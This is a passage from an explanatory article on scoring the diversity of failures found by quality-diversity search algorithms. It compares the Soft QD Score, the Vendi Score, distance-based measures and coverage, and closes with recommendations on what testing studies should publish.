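With a narrow kernel the two crashes count almost separately, and with a wide one they count almost as one. The ranking of tools A and B again reverses between the two. Kernel width now plays the role that cell size did, but the score changes smoothly and no longer depends on where cell borders fall.

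The integral is awkward to optimise directly, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis based their search algorithm, SQUAD, on a simpler lower bound. The bound is the sum of the fitness values minus a penalty for each pair of solutions, with larger penalties for closer pairs. It works well when the solutions are far apart, but it would be a poor way to score a crowded archive. For ten identical crashes of severity 6, the true scaled score is 6, while the lower bound is 60 − 45 × 6 = −210.

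To compare SQUAD with other methods, the researchers sorted each method's final solutions into 512 or 1,024 Voronoi cells and calculated the usual QD-score and coverage instead of the Soft QD Score. They also used the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different solutions from the similarity of every pair. For example, a set of two solutions scores 1 if they are identical and 2 if they are completely dissimilar.

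The two diversity measures often gave different results. The table shows results from a benchmark with 16 descriptors and 512 scoring cells. CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA are variants of CMA-ME and CMA-MAE that also use gradients.

| Method | Vendi Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SQUAD | 6.6 | 91% |
| CMA-MAEGA | 4.6 | 72% |
| CMA-MEGA | 3.7 | 99.8% |
| Dominated Novelty Search | 1.7 | 61% |

CMA-MEGA filled almost every cell but came third on the Vendi Score. In another task, CMA-MAEGA had slightly higher coverage than SQUAD but a lower Vendi Score, which Hedayatian and Nikolaidis attribute to its solutions being concentrated in a smaller region. Coverage also depends on the number of solutions. SQUAD kept 1,024 in this benchmark, while CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA had archives of 10,000 cells and so could have many more solutions to place in the 512 scoring cells.

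The Vendi Score also needs a kernel width. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis chose one at which two solutions as far apart as a typical random pair have a similarity of 0.37, so the two together count as about 1.87 solutions. A wider kernel would lower that count.

Unlike the Soft QD Score, the Vendi Score can fall when a search finds more failures. Two completely different failures score 2. If the search then finds eight copies of the first one, the score drops to about 1.38, because nine of the ten failures are now the same. A tester can remove near copies before computing the score, but that requires a rule for what counts as a copy.

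The Vendi Score ignores severity, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also multiplied it by the solutions' mean fitness. This product can fall when a search adds a mild failure. It makes no sense when the mean is negative, and they reported it as zero in those cases.

### Distances between failures

Simpler measures use the distances themselves. For maps with many dimensions, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues mention the average distance from each solution to its nearest neighbours. Another option is the average distance over all pairs. The two can rank archives differently, as in this example with four failures on a line from 0 to 1:

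| Positions of the failures | Average distance to the nearest neighbour | Average distance over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0.99, 1 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The average over all pairs ranks the first archive higher, even though that archive contains only two distinct groups. The nearest-neighbour average ranks the evenly spread archive higher, but it gives little information about how far apart the groups in the first archive are.

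Both averages can fall when a search finds a new kind of failure. For example, failures at 0 and 1 have an average distance of 1 by either measure. A third failure at 0.5 lowers the average over all pairs to 0.67 and the nearest-neighbour average to 0.5. This may partly explain the shorter distances between the lander's final states. The covering radius can't grow when a search checks another case, but it describes only the largest gap.

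Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum distance at which two solutions count as different and then calculating how much of the space is filled. The minimum distance again acts as a cell size, and the right value is hard to guess. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tuned such a threshold for a rival search method in their maze tasks, trying nine values between 0.0001 and 3. The best value was 0.01 when the descriptor recorded two points on the robot's path and 3 when it recorded 1,000.

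A simple count of failures that are at least a minimum distance apart can also depend on the order in which the tester considers them. Suppose three failures lie at 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the minimum distance is 1. A tester who starts at 0 counts two failures, the ones at 0 and 1.2, but a tester who starts at 0.6 counts only that one, because the other two are too close to it.

A later version of Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis's paper proposes two further measures, the Effective Diversity Ratio and the Coverage Diversity Score. Neither is as widely known as the QD-score, so a study that uses them should include their formulas.

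### What a study should publish

Readers can apply any of these measures themselves if a study publishes its tests and settings:

- **Every test.** The record should give the descriptor, the severity and the verdict for each test, including those that the archive rejected. With the test case itself, such as the lander's starting force, others can also rerun the agent and try a different descriptor.
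- **The map.** Readers need the limits and scaling of each axis, and the rule for cases outside the limits. A regular grid also needs the number of intervals per axis, and a Voronoi map needs its centres and distance formula.
- **The fitness scale.** This includes the offset, the values used for normalization and the threshold for a failure.
- **The budget.** The study should count every run of the agent, including repeated runs of the same test.
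- **The formulas.** Even familiar names need them, because "coverage", for example, has more than one definition.
- **Scores at several resolutions.** Grids of 10, 20, 40 and 80 intervals per axis nest inside one another, so readers can see how the scores change without the confusion of shifting borders.

The record of tests need not be large. For the lander study's 5,000 tests, recording two descriptor values, a severity and a verdict per test would take 20,000 numbers. Even the 5.4 million evaluations in each main CMA-MAE run would take only about 65 megabytes, with three four-byte numbers per evaluation.

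If a full record is impractical, a tester can log every test on a separate fine map and keep the worst case in each cell, much as Norstein and colleagues did with their creatures and terrains. A map with 240 intervals per axis is convenient because its cells merge exactly into coarser grids, such as those with 120, 80, 60, 48, 40, 30, 24 or 20 intervals per axis. If the severity scale doesn't rank every failure above every success, the tester also needs to record whether any test in each cell failed.

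Published settings alone may not be enough to reproduce a score. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis could not exactly replicate AURORA's results, even though they used the published settings and contacted the original researchers. With the original record of tests, they could at least have recalculated AURORA's scores on their own grid.
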